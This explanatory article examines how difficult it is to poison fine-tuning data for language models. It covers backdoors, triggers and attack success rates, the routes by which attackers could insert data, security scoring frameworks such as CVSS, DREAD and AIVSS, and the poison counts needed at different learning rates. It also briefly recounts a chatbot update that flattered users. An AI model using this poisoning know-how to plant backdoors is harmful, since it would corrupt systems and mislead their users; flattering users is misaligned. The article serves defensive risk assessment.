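# Attack complexity of data poisoning during fine-tuning of large language models

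## What is fine-tuning poisoning, and what does attack complexity mean?

Fine-tuning poisoning is an attack on a language model through the data used to fine-tune it. Developers often fine-tune a model that already works, which means training it further on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task or shape how it behaves. An attacker who can add or alter examples in that dataset may be able to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Attack complexity is how hard this is to do. It covers what the attacker must know, what they must be able to access and how much work the attack takes. Security frameworks use quite different formulas to rate this difficulty, so a rating is hard to interpret without knowing which framework it comes from.

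### How a model gets its training, and from whom

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model, most of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to better predict the next word or piece of a word. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. A fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

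The difference comes first from supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model example prompts, each with a good answer, and trains it to produce those answers. The learning rule is the same as in pretraining, and only the data differ. Whoever writes the answers therefore has a small influence on how the finished model behaves.

A second stage uses human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, or vote a single answer up or down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements and adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Many recent training procedures add a stage in which a program checks the answers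 to mathematics or coding problems.

The amount of data shrinks sharply from one training stage to the next. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every stage, so the models are unusually well documented. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning used 2.1 million supervised examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe. Smaller projects use far less. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish models, used 77,574 instructions.

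Much of this material comes from outside the developer. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, supplied 302,406 of the Olmo prompts, or about one in seven. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one fine-tuning set drawn from 67 sources and another from 79, including open, licensed and machine-generated data. Human evaluators checked a subset of each candidate source before automatic filtering, though a subset can miss a handful of bad examples. People wrote or adapted about half of the PLLuM instructions. For preference data, Lambert describes an industry of vendors who deliver judgements in weekly batches, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as small.

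Ordinary users are the remaining source. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company thought that several changes, including the use of these votes, had combined to cause this behavior. The episode shows that votes from the public can affect the weights of a widely used product, although nobody was attacking it.

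### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025, glossary) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. As a harmless example, someone could plant examples in a dataset so that an English-speaking assistant switches to German whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. The switch is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, and the phrase is its trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used this switch in some of their pretraining experiments, where they could measure it without first fine-tuning the model.

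They measured it in three ways. The attack success rate is the share of test messages with the trigger on which the model changes language. If 90 out of 100 such messages get a German reply, the rate is 90%. Clean accuracy is the share of messages without the trigger on which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for messages with a phrase that resembles the trigger. The two accuracy figures matter because a model that answered every message in German would have a perfect attack success rate but would be easy to detect.

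Attack success rates from different studies are often not comparable. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) covers attacks on one kind of task and defines the rate as the fraction of replies to that task that contain the attacker's chosen content. These attacks don't need a secret phrase, since a request for a summary, for example, is enough to bring the content out. Some attacks during fine-tuning leave no backdoor. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which a model becomes, for example, less ready to refuse harmful requests in general, even without a cue.

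Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers also use the word "stealthy" inconsistently. Some call an attack stealthy when its poisoned examples are hard to detect, and others when it needs to poison only a small fraction of the data. To avoid this confusion, we can measure the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples in a dataset, and the poison share, which is the fraction of the dataset they make up. A dataset of 20,000 examples with 20 poisoned has a poison count of 20 and a poison share of 0.1%.

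An attack success rate also leaves out how hard it would be for an attacker to get the poisoned examples into the training data. Souly and colleagues built their fine-tuning datasets themselves, poisoned examples included, so their experiments measure only what happens once the examples are in place. Getting them there may be the larger part of an attack's complexity.

### Prompt injection and edited weights

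Prompt injection is easy to confuse with poisoning because both work through text, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. NIST defines it by the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. For instance, an assistant that reads a web page may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden there. The effect ends if the page is removed. A poisoned model's behaviour is stored in its weights, so it persists across conversations and is copied with the model. A backdoor needs a cue in the prompt, but the cue only triggers behaviour the model learned earlier. Li and colleagues make the same distinction and exclude any attack that does not involve updating the model's parameters (its weights).

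Fine-tuning poisoning also differs from what NIST calls model poisoning, in which the attacker skips the dataset and changes the model file directly or takes over the training procedure. The security organisation OWASP puts both under one heading, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, which also covers malware inside model files. This grouping is reasonable for a list of dangers but awkward for judging difficulty, because the two attackers need such different access. Li and colleagues describe BadEdit, a weight-editing method that needs only about 15 samples to insert a backdoor but requires the attacker to be able to read and rewrite the model's weights. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through data alone, the attacker can insert a small number of examples but cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm, the order of the data or the instructions the model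 receives in use.

Fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains a model on it, are a borderline case of poisoning. A malicious customer chooses the whole dataset, and NIST counts such access as a form of control over the model. Attack complexity is a harder and more interesting question when an honest developer chooses the data and the attacker supplies only some of it.

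### Why an easy attack is not always a serious one

Complexity is one of four things that people tend to run together when they call an attack dangerous. Likelihood is the chance that someone carries the attack out successfully within some period, such as a year. Severity is the harm done if they do. Risk combines likelihood and severity, in the simplest version by multiplying them:

risk = likelihood × severity

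Complexity affects the formula only indirectly, through likelihood. Likelihood also depends on how many people are in a position to attack, what their motives are, and how much they fear getting caught. An attack that takes little skill may never happen because nobody gains from it.

This example uses invented figures for a firm whose assistant answers customers and can approve refunds. In one attack, a few users upvote every reply that contains exclamation marks until the assistant uses them constantly. This is easy, and the firm estimates a 50% chance of it each year, but the repair would cost $200, so the risk is $100 a year. In another attack, someone with inside knowledge plants a backdoor that makes the assistant approve any refund when a certain phrase appears. This takes patience and the right job, and the firm estimates a 1% chance of it each year. The loss would be $1 million, so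 the risk is $10,000 a year, a hundred times as much. Ranking the attacks by ease would therefore put the smaller risk first.

An attack success rate of 90% means that the backdoor works nine times in ten once it is in the model. The rate doesn't measure an attacker's chance of planting the backdoor, so it doesn't belong in the formula as a likelihood either.

### Knowledge, access and effort

Complexity itself has parts, and three of them cover most of what researchers assume about attackers.

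Knowledge is what the attacker must find out beforehand. Li and colleagues divide it into knowledge of the task and its data, the victim's fine-tuning settings, and the defences in place. Security researchers often reduce these to a scale from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows almost nothing about the system, to white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about it.

Access is what the attacker must be able to change or use. The most common assumption in Li and colleagues' survey is that the attacker can put malicious examples into the fine-tuning data. The other kinds of access in the survey are access to the weights, the ability to publish an add-on module that others will download and merge into their models, and the use of a fine-tuning service.

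Effort is how many examples an attacker with the necessary knowledge and access must produce, how long that takes and what it costs. Fendley and colleagues call part of this "efficiency", meaning the size of the attack's effect relative to the amount of data poisoned.

The parts of attack complexity can vary independently, so a single grade of "low" or "high" hides important differences between attacks. BadEdit takes little effort but requires a great deal of access. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks that extract private training records, includes a version that needs much less access. Its attacker contributes a few samples and never sees the training process, but knows how the target records are laid out and has a stand-in model to practise on. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure.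 That assumption can make an attack look easier than it would be for an outsider.

### A firm, its data and three attackers

Suppose a firm wants an assistant for its customers. It downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to use, and fine-tunes it on 20,000 examples. That is fewer than the PLLuM team used and about twice the roughly 10,000 that Lambert gives for the supervised stage of early assistants. The firm takes 15,000 of the examples from a public dataset and pays contractors to write 4,000. The other 1,000 are user votes on replies from an earlier version of the assistant.

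Each source lets in a different attacker.

| Attacker | Source and its size | What the attacker controls | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public dataset, 15,000 examples (75%) | Prompts and answers in their own contributions | A place among the dataset's contributors, and the luck that the firm picks this dataset |
| Contractor | Commissioned examples, 4,000 (20%) | Prompts and answers in their own assignments | The job |
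| User | Feedback, 1,000 examples (5%) | Prompts and votes, but not the text of the replies | An account with the assistant |

None of the three controls a whole source. The outsider is one contributor among many and may not know that the firm exists. Public data is still a well-recognised entry point for poisoned data. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets alongside web scraping and outside vendors. The contractor knows much more, since the firm has to explain what it wants, but the firm also knows who the contractor is. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route and add that its feasibility in practice has been studied less than that of poisoning through the public web.

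The user seems to be the weakest attacker, because the model writes every reply and the user can only prompt and vote. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that prompting and voting can be enough to plant false facts in a model. They used simulated feedback logs and fairly small models, not a live product, so it remains unclear how much of the effect would survive a real company's filtering.

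The size of each source also affects the chance of catching poisoned examples. Suppose one of the three attackers places 20 poisoned examples, and the firm checks 100 random examples from each source. The check has about an 88% chance of including at least one poisoned example if they are in the feedback, about 40% if they are among the contractors' examples, and about 12% if they are in the public dataset. Even if the check includes one, the person checking still has to recognise it as poisoned.

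## How do security frameworks score the difficulty of an attack?

Most systems for rating the difficulty of an attack come from ordinary software security. Their designers had in mind bugs that an attacker finds and exploits. A poisoner may not need a bug, because a training program that learns from bad examples is working as its developers intended. Security teams still use these systems to rate poisoning. In most of them a high number means an easy attack, but under the Common Criteria a high number means a hard one. Some systems leave out the attacker's knowledge almost entirely.

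### Exploitability in CVSS 3.1

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to score a software flaw from 0 to 10. Its owner is FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation that helps security teams respond to incidents. In version 3.1 the main score, known as the base score, is roughly the sum of two parts. One is impact, the harm to the secrecy, integrity and availability of data and services. The other is exploitability, which reflects how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

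exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

An assessor chooses a level for each factor, and each level has a fixed weight.

| Factor | What the assessor asks | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker get? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
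| Privileges required | What rights must the attacker already have on the system? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Must somebody else take part? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The weights for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50 if the attack can do harm outside the part of the system that contains the flaw.

Suppose anyone on the internet can exploit a flaw without an account or help from a user. With low attack complexity, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89, the highest possible value. With high complexity, it is 2.22, or 43% less. If the flaw also does the greatest possible harm, the base score falls from 9.8 to 8.1, or from "critical" to "high". Because the formula multiplies the weights, the effect is smaller for attacks that are already hard for another reason. If the attacker has to physically touch the machine, the same change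 in complexity lowers the score by only about 0.4 points. Harm generally counts for more than ease, since impact can contribute about 6 points and exploitability less than 4.

FIRST defines attack complexity as high when the attacker can't succeed at will and must put in some measurable effort beforehand. Complexity is low when the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. The definition therefore mixes effort with reliability, even though an attack that takes weeks to prepare might then work every time.

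What the attacker knows hardly affects the score. FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target well, including its general configuration and default defences. If the attack works only in a particular configuration, the assessor assumes that configuration too. These rules are sensible for a bug in a widely sold product, which thousands of people can study, but less suitable for poisoning. In the example of the firm and its assistant, much of the difference between the contractor and the outsider is what each knows about the firm, which an assessor using CVSS 3.1 would mostly ignore.

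FIRST's working group set the weights by sorting real flaws into severity groups and then, with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, adjusting the formula until it reproduced those groups to within half a point. The weights are therefore not probabilities. A weight of 0.44 doesn't mean that 44% of attempts succeed, or that attackers are 43% less likely to try than with a weight of 0.77.

Two assessors can also choose different levels for the same flaw. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database, and its analysts rescore flaws that vendors have already rated. One comparison, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025), includes a flaw that Zscaler rated high for attack complexity. NIST's analyst rated it low, having found no timing problem, no secret that the attacker needed and no need to intercept traffic. The two agreed on only four of the eight base metrics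 for this flaw. Attack complexity has only two levels, so assessors cannot choose a middle value, and the choice changes the exploitability score by a factor of 1.75 under the same formula, which NIST publishes in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*.

### Defences and conditions in CVSS 4.0

FIRST released version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System in November 2023 and split attack complexity into two metrics. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains why. Version 3.1 gives the same "high" rating to an attack that must defeat a security measure and an attack that must win a race condition, which means it works only if events happen in the right order. An attacker can often win a race by trying repeatedly, but defeating a measure such as address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, takes much more engineering.

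The new specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), limits attack complexity to what the attacker must do to get around built-in security measures. Complexity is high if the attacker must evade such a measure or obtain a secret, such as a key, that background research would not reveal. The time and the number of attempts no longer affect the rating. A new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that the attack needs but that exist for reasons other than security, such as a race condition or a position on the network between the victim and the service the victim is using. An attack that depends on such a condition may work only occasionally.

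Version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores attack complexity and attack requirements separately, while version 3.1 puts both under one heading. In a poisoning attack, a filter that a fine-tuning service runs on every uploaded dataset would come under attack complexity, and the chance that a developer chooses the poisoned dataset would come under attack requirements. A filter that a single firm has written for itself affects neither metric, because FIRST, which maintains CVSS, puts defences specific to one target into a separate environmental adjustment.

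FIRST also refined the other exploitability metrics. User interaction now has three levels, depending on whether someone other than the attacker does nothing, takes part unintentionally or takes a specific, deliberate step. An account that attackers can create for themselves generally doesn't count as a privilege. FIRST kept the assumption about the attacker's knowledge and now asks assessors to imagine an attacker with perfect knowledge of the flaw.

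CVSS 4.0 scores are based on expert opinion about which flaws are worse, not on an exploitability formula or records of attacks. FIRST sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts then compared the sets with each other, and FIRST ranked them with Elo, the method that turns the results of chess games into player ratings. Five members of the working group marked where they thought "medium", "high" and "critical" should begin, and FIRST used the average of their answers.

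The sorting also partly undoes the split between attack complexity and attack requirements, because it puts both on one scale with only two levels. An attack is on the more severe level if its complexity is low and it has no special requirements. Every other attack is on the less severe level, whether it has to overcome a defence, depends on a lucky condition, or both. FIRST then makes a small adjustment within each set, so an attack with both obstacles still scores slightly lower than an attack with one. Readers can tell which obstacle an attack faces only from the individual metrics, which FIRST requires publishers to give along with the score.

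FIRST calls the CVSS base score a measure of severity and warns against using it alone to judge risk. The score already includes how easy the attack is, whereas severity in the formula risk = likelihood × severity means only the harm. A team that multiplies the score by a likelihood would count the ease of the attack twice.

### DREAD and the trouble with averages

DREAD is an older and simpler system from Microsoft. Its name lists its five factors: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In the original version, the assessor rates each from 1 to 10 and takes the average:

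DREAD score = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) ÷ 5

In DREAD, reproducibility is how reliably the attack works, exploitability is how much work it takes to launch, and discoverability is how easily someone could find the weakness. Unlike CVSS 3.1, DREAD therefore separates effort from reliability.

Accounts of DREAD's origin differ slightly. David LeBlanc, who documented it with Michael Howard in the book *Writing Secure Code*, recalls on Microsoft's website that it came out of a security drive for Visual Studio, the company's programming tools. The University of Wisconsin–Madison course text *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) credits Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team with starting DREAD.

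Microsoft's developers could already rate a threat by multiplying its probability by its damage, each on a scale from 1 to 10. According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, team members usually disagreed about such ratings, and DREAD's more specific questions would help them agree. The guide uses a coarser version of DREAD that rates each category from 1 to 3 and adds the ratings instead of averaging them. A total of 12 to 15 is high risk, 8 to 11 is medium and 5 to 7 is low. Exploitability is rated 3 if a novice programmer could carry out the attack in a short time, 2 if it takes a skilled programmer, and 1 if it takes an extremely skilled person with in-depth knowledge every time. This rating counts knowledge only as part of a general impression of skill.

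The extra questions don't seem to have ended the arguments. Adam Shostack, a long-standing critic of DREAD, complains in *The DREAD Pirates* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that raters are inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale. Nobody can say what makes an exploitability of 6 different from a 7. The difference can matter if a team decides to fix everything above 6.5, because a single point can then determine whether a flaw gets fixed. Discoverability causes particular trouble because it can go from 1 to 10 overnight when someone publishes the flaw. Microsoft repeatedly found that DREAD gave different answers from the company's separate ratings for flaws reported from outside, and it moved to a "bug bar", a set of agreed severity levels for different kinds of bug.

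LeBlanc's own objection is that averaging the ratings can give a trivial nuisance the same score as a catastrophic flaw. A nuisance such as pop-up windows, with a damage of 1 and a 10 for everything else, scores 8.2. So does a catastrophic flaw that is hard to find, with a discoverability of 1 and a 10 for everything else. Averaging also limits how much difficulty can affect the score. Changing exploitability from 10 (the easiest attack) to 1 (the hardest) lowers the score by only 1.8 points.

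LeBlanc suggested rating each factor on three levels and scoring a flaw in two steps. Damage, reliability and the number of affected users would determine its severity, and exploitability and discoverability could then raise its priority but not lower it. LeBlanc presented this as a personal idea that Microsoft was hardly using, but the reasoning is good, because severity stays fairly constant while ease of exploitation varies from one customer to another. The same is true of poisoning, since the same backdoor is much easier to plant at a firm that accepts data from anyone.

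### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards. Independent laboratories test each product and must decide how strong an attacker it should withstand. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calls this strength attack potential. The evaluator acts as an attacker with a given potential and tries to break the product. *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) explains that developers use the same scale to state which attackers they had in mind.

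An evaluator calculates the attack potential by adding points for five factors. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a presentation to an industry body for secure devices, gives the two ends of each factor's scale.

| Factor | Few points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (several kinds of expert) |
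| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (critical secrets) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) | 10 (difficult access) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several custom-built tools) |

The most difficult attack on this scale would get 57 points. Harder attacks get more points, whereas in CVSS and DREAD they get lower scores. Because the evaluator adds the points, one factor alone can make an attack hard. An attack that needs critical secrets gets 11 points for that, even if a layman could carry out the rest in an afternoon. An assessor using CVSS would assume that the attacker already had most of this knowledge.

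The total falls into one of five bands. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, which also certifies products, lists them as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. Testing has five levels. The product must withstand a Basic attacker at the two lowest levels, an Enhanced-Basic attacker at the third, a Moderate attacker at the fourth and a High attacker at the fifth.

Smartcards have their own version, with different points. A product gets no rating if an attack with 15 points or fewer succeeds. If the easiest successful attack needs 16 to 20 points, the product withstands a Basic attacker. It withstands an Enhanced-Basic attacker at 21 to 24 points, a Moderate attacker at 25 to 30, and a High attacker at 31 or more. Totals from the smartcard version and the general methodology are not interchangeable, so a total is hard to interpret without knowing which version it came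 from.

The smartcard version also scores identification (working out the attack for the first time) separately from exploitation (carrying it out again with that knowledge). A similar separation would help with poisoning, because a research team may spend months finding out what kind of backdoor survives training, while someone who reads the published results can skip most of that work. A single total doesn't show whose effort the assessor is rating.

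O'Donoghue thinks the smartcard method is a poor fit for modern software. It concentrates on physical attacks, while the owners of connected devices worry more about remote attacks that an attacker can repeat on many devices. It also doesn't really deal with attacks that have several parts. In O'Donoghue's example, an attack on the protected area of a phone chip used four flaws. Each flaw alone scored 6 to 8 points for identification. Together they would score 24 to 32, enough to move the attack from the bottom of the smartcard scale to near the top. Poisoning raises the same problem. An attacker may have to learn which data a firm uses, get examples into it, avoid the firm's checks and later reach the finished model, and this whole sequence may be hard even if each step is easy.

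O'Donoghue's group of attack experts is working on a rating method for software. The group has not yet decided whether a condition such as a victim opening a file should affect the rating, since this is partly a matter of likelihood. It also lists AI agents as a new topic under the time an attack takes. On any scale that gives points for months of skilled work, an attack loses points if an agent can do the same work in days.

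### Likelihood scores and decision trees

OWASP wrote its general Risk Rating Methodology mainly with web applications in mind. The assessor scores a set of factors from 0 to 9 and averages them into a likelihood. Some factors concern the attackers: their skill, motive, opportunity and number. Others concern the weakness, such as how easy it is to find and exploit and whether the defenders would notice. The assessor rates impact separately and reads the overall risk from a grid. The methodology is unusual in including motive, which makes the result closer to a real likelihood than any score based on technical difficulty. However, motive is also one of the hardest things for a firm to know about strangers.

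Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. The assessor answers questions such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw and whether an attacker could automate the attack. Each branch ends in an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Different organisations use different trees because the maker of a product and a customer who runs it have different decisions to make. A decision tree avoids the false precision of a score such as 6.7, but someone still has to choose the questions and decide which answers lead to which action.

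### AIVSS and the powers of an agent

AIVSS is OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as databases or email. Version 0.8 starts with a CVSS 4.0 score for a flaw and raises it according to what the agent is able to do. OWASP rules out CVSS 3.1 scores as a starting point because the two versions have different metrics. The calculation has two steps:

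uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten properties of the agent: its freedom to act without human approval, the power of its tools, how far ordinary language controls it, its use of context, its unpredictability, its opacity, its memory between sessions, its ability to take on different identities, its interactions with other agents and its ability to modify itself.

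The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if no exploit is known. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, arguing that a demonstration is easily turned into a real attack when the attack is written in ordinary language and AI can help write it. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

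For example, suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, the agent has a factor sum of 5, and a demonstration exists. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or 1.94. The AIVSS score is then 7.9 with no protections, 6.6 with partial protections and 5.3 with strong ones. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so the flaw would be high with no protections and medium with partial or strong ones.

None of the ten properties describes the attacker. The difficulty of an attack affects the AIVSS score only through the CVSS score and, to a small extent, the threat multiplier. Difficulty matters less as the agent becomes more powerful, because a lower CVSS score leaves more room for uplift. Suppose two flaws differ only in how hard they are to exploit, and have CVSS scores of 3.0 and 5.0. In an agent with a factor sum of 8 and the default multiplier, their AIVSS scores are 8.4 and 8.9. The gap has shrunk from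 two points to half a point, and both flaws are now rated high.

AIVSS has reason to count an agent's powers, because they can increase the harm from an attack. OWASP's example is a database flaw that is already dangerous in a passive reporting tool but becomes far worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. However, the original CVSS metrics are a better guide to how hard the attack is than the AIVSS score. The mitigation factor makes the AIVSS score even harder to interpret, since it covers both protections that make an attack harder and protections that limit the damage.

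OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. It advises users not to average scores or rank flaws within a band, so a 9.7 is not meaningfully worse than a 9.4. It is also developing an SSVC decision tree for agents, to be used alongside the scores when deciding what to fix.

### Classifying attacks without scoring them

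Some of the best-known documents on AI security classify attacks without rating their difficulty. The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, groups them by the stage of learning the attacker targets and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, such as control over training data. These categories describe what an attacker would need, but NIST doesn't score those needs or rank attacks by them.

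MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, modelled on a similar catalogue for ordinary computer networks. Its entry Poison Training Data covers changes to the data or its labels. The catalogue groups techniques by their purpose in an attack, such as preparing resources or keeping access to a system. This grouping helps defenders plan for a whole attack, of which poisoning may be only a part.

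OWASP's list of ten major risks for applications that use language models includes data and model poisoning as LLM04:2025. The entry describes the risk, gives example scenarios and suggests ways to prevent them. Its position in the list does not measure how hard the attack is, and the entry is not enough evidence that poisoning is easy.

Categories can be useful without scores. Two assessors can usually agree on a category such as "the attacker controls some of the training data", even before anyone has run an experiment. But categories don't help a team choose which threats to address when it has ten on its list and time for only three.

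### What poisoning researchers measure

Researchers who test poisoning attacks rarely use CVSS or DREAD. Fendley and colleagues found few standard measures across the studies they reviewed and proposed definitions for six. Two are the attack success rate and efficiency, in the senses already given. The other four are as follows:

- Clean performance is a broader form of clean accuracy. It can combine several measurements, since a single accuracy figure suits only models that sort inputs into classes.
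- Persistence is how well the planted behaviour survives new conditions, such as further fine-tuning on clean data, a defence or a change of task.
- Clean label is a yes-or-no property. An attack has it if a human judge would accept the label on every poisoned example as correct.
- Stealthiness is how well the attack escapes detection by software or human reviewers. It has one version for the poisoned data and another for the finished model.

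Efficiency comes closest of the six to measuring effort, but it counts examples and leaves out hours, money and skill. An attack that needs very few examples can still be expensive if each one takes an expert a week. Clean label and data stealthiness affect the attacker's chance of getting past a reviewer, such as the person at the firm who checks 100 random examples. None of the six measures how hard it is to become a contributor to the dataset.

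Fendley and colleagues record some of the attacker's access separately, in a description of how each attack works. This description covers whether the attacker changes only the data or also the training procedure, and whether the attacker must add a trigger to the model's input once the model is in use. If ordinary inputs bring out the behaviour, the attacker doesn't need the access to the finished model that a secret trigger would require.

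Experimental measures are hard to translate into security scores, even where the two seem to cover the same thing. Attack success rate measures reliability, which is part of attack complexity in CVSS 3.1, but FIRST gives no percentage at which success becomes "repeatable". An assessor could reasonably rate a backdoor that works 60% of the time as low complexity, because the attacker can try again, or as high complexity, because any single attempt may fail. Neither the CVSS exploitability metrics nor DREAD covers persistence, although a backdoor that disappears at the next round of fine-tuning is much less useful to an attacker.

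### Which parts of difficulty each system counts

The table uses knowledge, access and effort in the same sense as before, and adds reliability, meaning how consistently the attack works once the attacker launches it.

| System | Knowledge | Access | Effort | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | Mostly assumed | Attack vector, privileges, user interaction | Part of attack complexity | Part of attack complexity |
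| CVSS 4.0 | Only secrets specific to the target | Attack vector, privileges, user interaction, some attack requirements | Effort to get round defences | Part of attack requirements |
| DREAD | Part of exploitability and discoverability | Part of exploitability | Exploitability | Reproducibility |
| Common Criteria attack potential | Knowledge of the product, expertise | Window of opportunity | Time, equipment | No separate factor |
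| OWASP Risk Rating | Skill, ease of discovery | Opportunity | Ease of exploitation | No separate factor |
| SSVC | Not directly | Depends on the tree | Whether the attack can run automatically | Not directly |
| AIVSS 0.8 | As in CVSS 4.0 | As in CVSS 4.0 | As in CVSS 4.0, plus whether an exploit exists | As in CVSS 4.0 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Classified, no score | Classified, no score | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS and OWASP LLM04 | Described, no score | Described, no score | No | No |
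| Fendley and colleagues | No | Described separately | Efficiency, in examples only | Attack success rate, persistence |

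## What must the attacker know about the model and its training?

Assessors mostly take the attacker's knowledge for granted under CVSS but count it as part of the difficulty under the Common Criteria. The better approach for fine-tuning poisoning depends on how much the attacker has to find out. The attacker might need to know about the model being fine-tuned, the training settings, the rest of the dataset and any later training.

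In experiments, attackers have succeeded with little knowledge of the starting model or the training settings. Knowing the rest of the dataset can matter a great deal, though a rough idea of it may be enough. Later training weakens many backdoors. Most attackers who overcame this without seeing the developer's data had control of the model's weights, which someone who only contributes examples doesn't have.

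### The starting model

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists what earlier studies of language models assumed an attacker could do. Most of these studies assumed some control over the data but no access to the model.

Poisoning can work even when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model and its training. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They knew which model they were attacking, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service trains it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) simulated an attacker who knew even less and added documents to the pretraining data without knowing the model's architecture, how it splits text into tokens, or the format that separates a user's message from the reply. Three of the four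 attacks still had a measurable effect on the finished chatbot. This is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning, because pretraining gives an attacker far more room to insert poisoned data.

One kind of attack seems to require knowing exactly which model the victim starts from. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on that data picks up the trait anyway. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used this effect in several experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* and note that, according to earlier work, it requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. An attacker who wants poisoned examples with no visible sign of the planted behaviour may therefore have to know which model the victim uses. The attacker can easily find this out if the victim fine-tunes a popular open-weight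 model and tells its customers so.

An attacker who is uncertain about the model will also find it hard to judge how many poisoned examples are enough. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B learned a backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, needed a few thousand, although its training set was also smaller. An attacker can allow for this by planting more examples, but that takes more work and increases the risk of discovery.

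### The training settings

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000 examples, they needed 90 poisoned examples to get an attack success rate above 80% with the service's learning-rate setting at 1, but only 20 with it at 16. An attacker who doesn't know the rate can still plan for a low one by using more poisoned examples.

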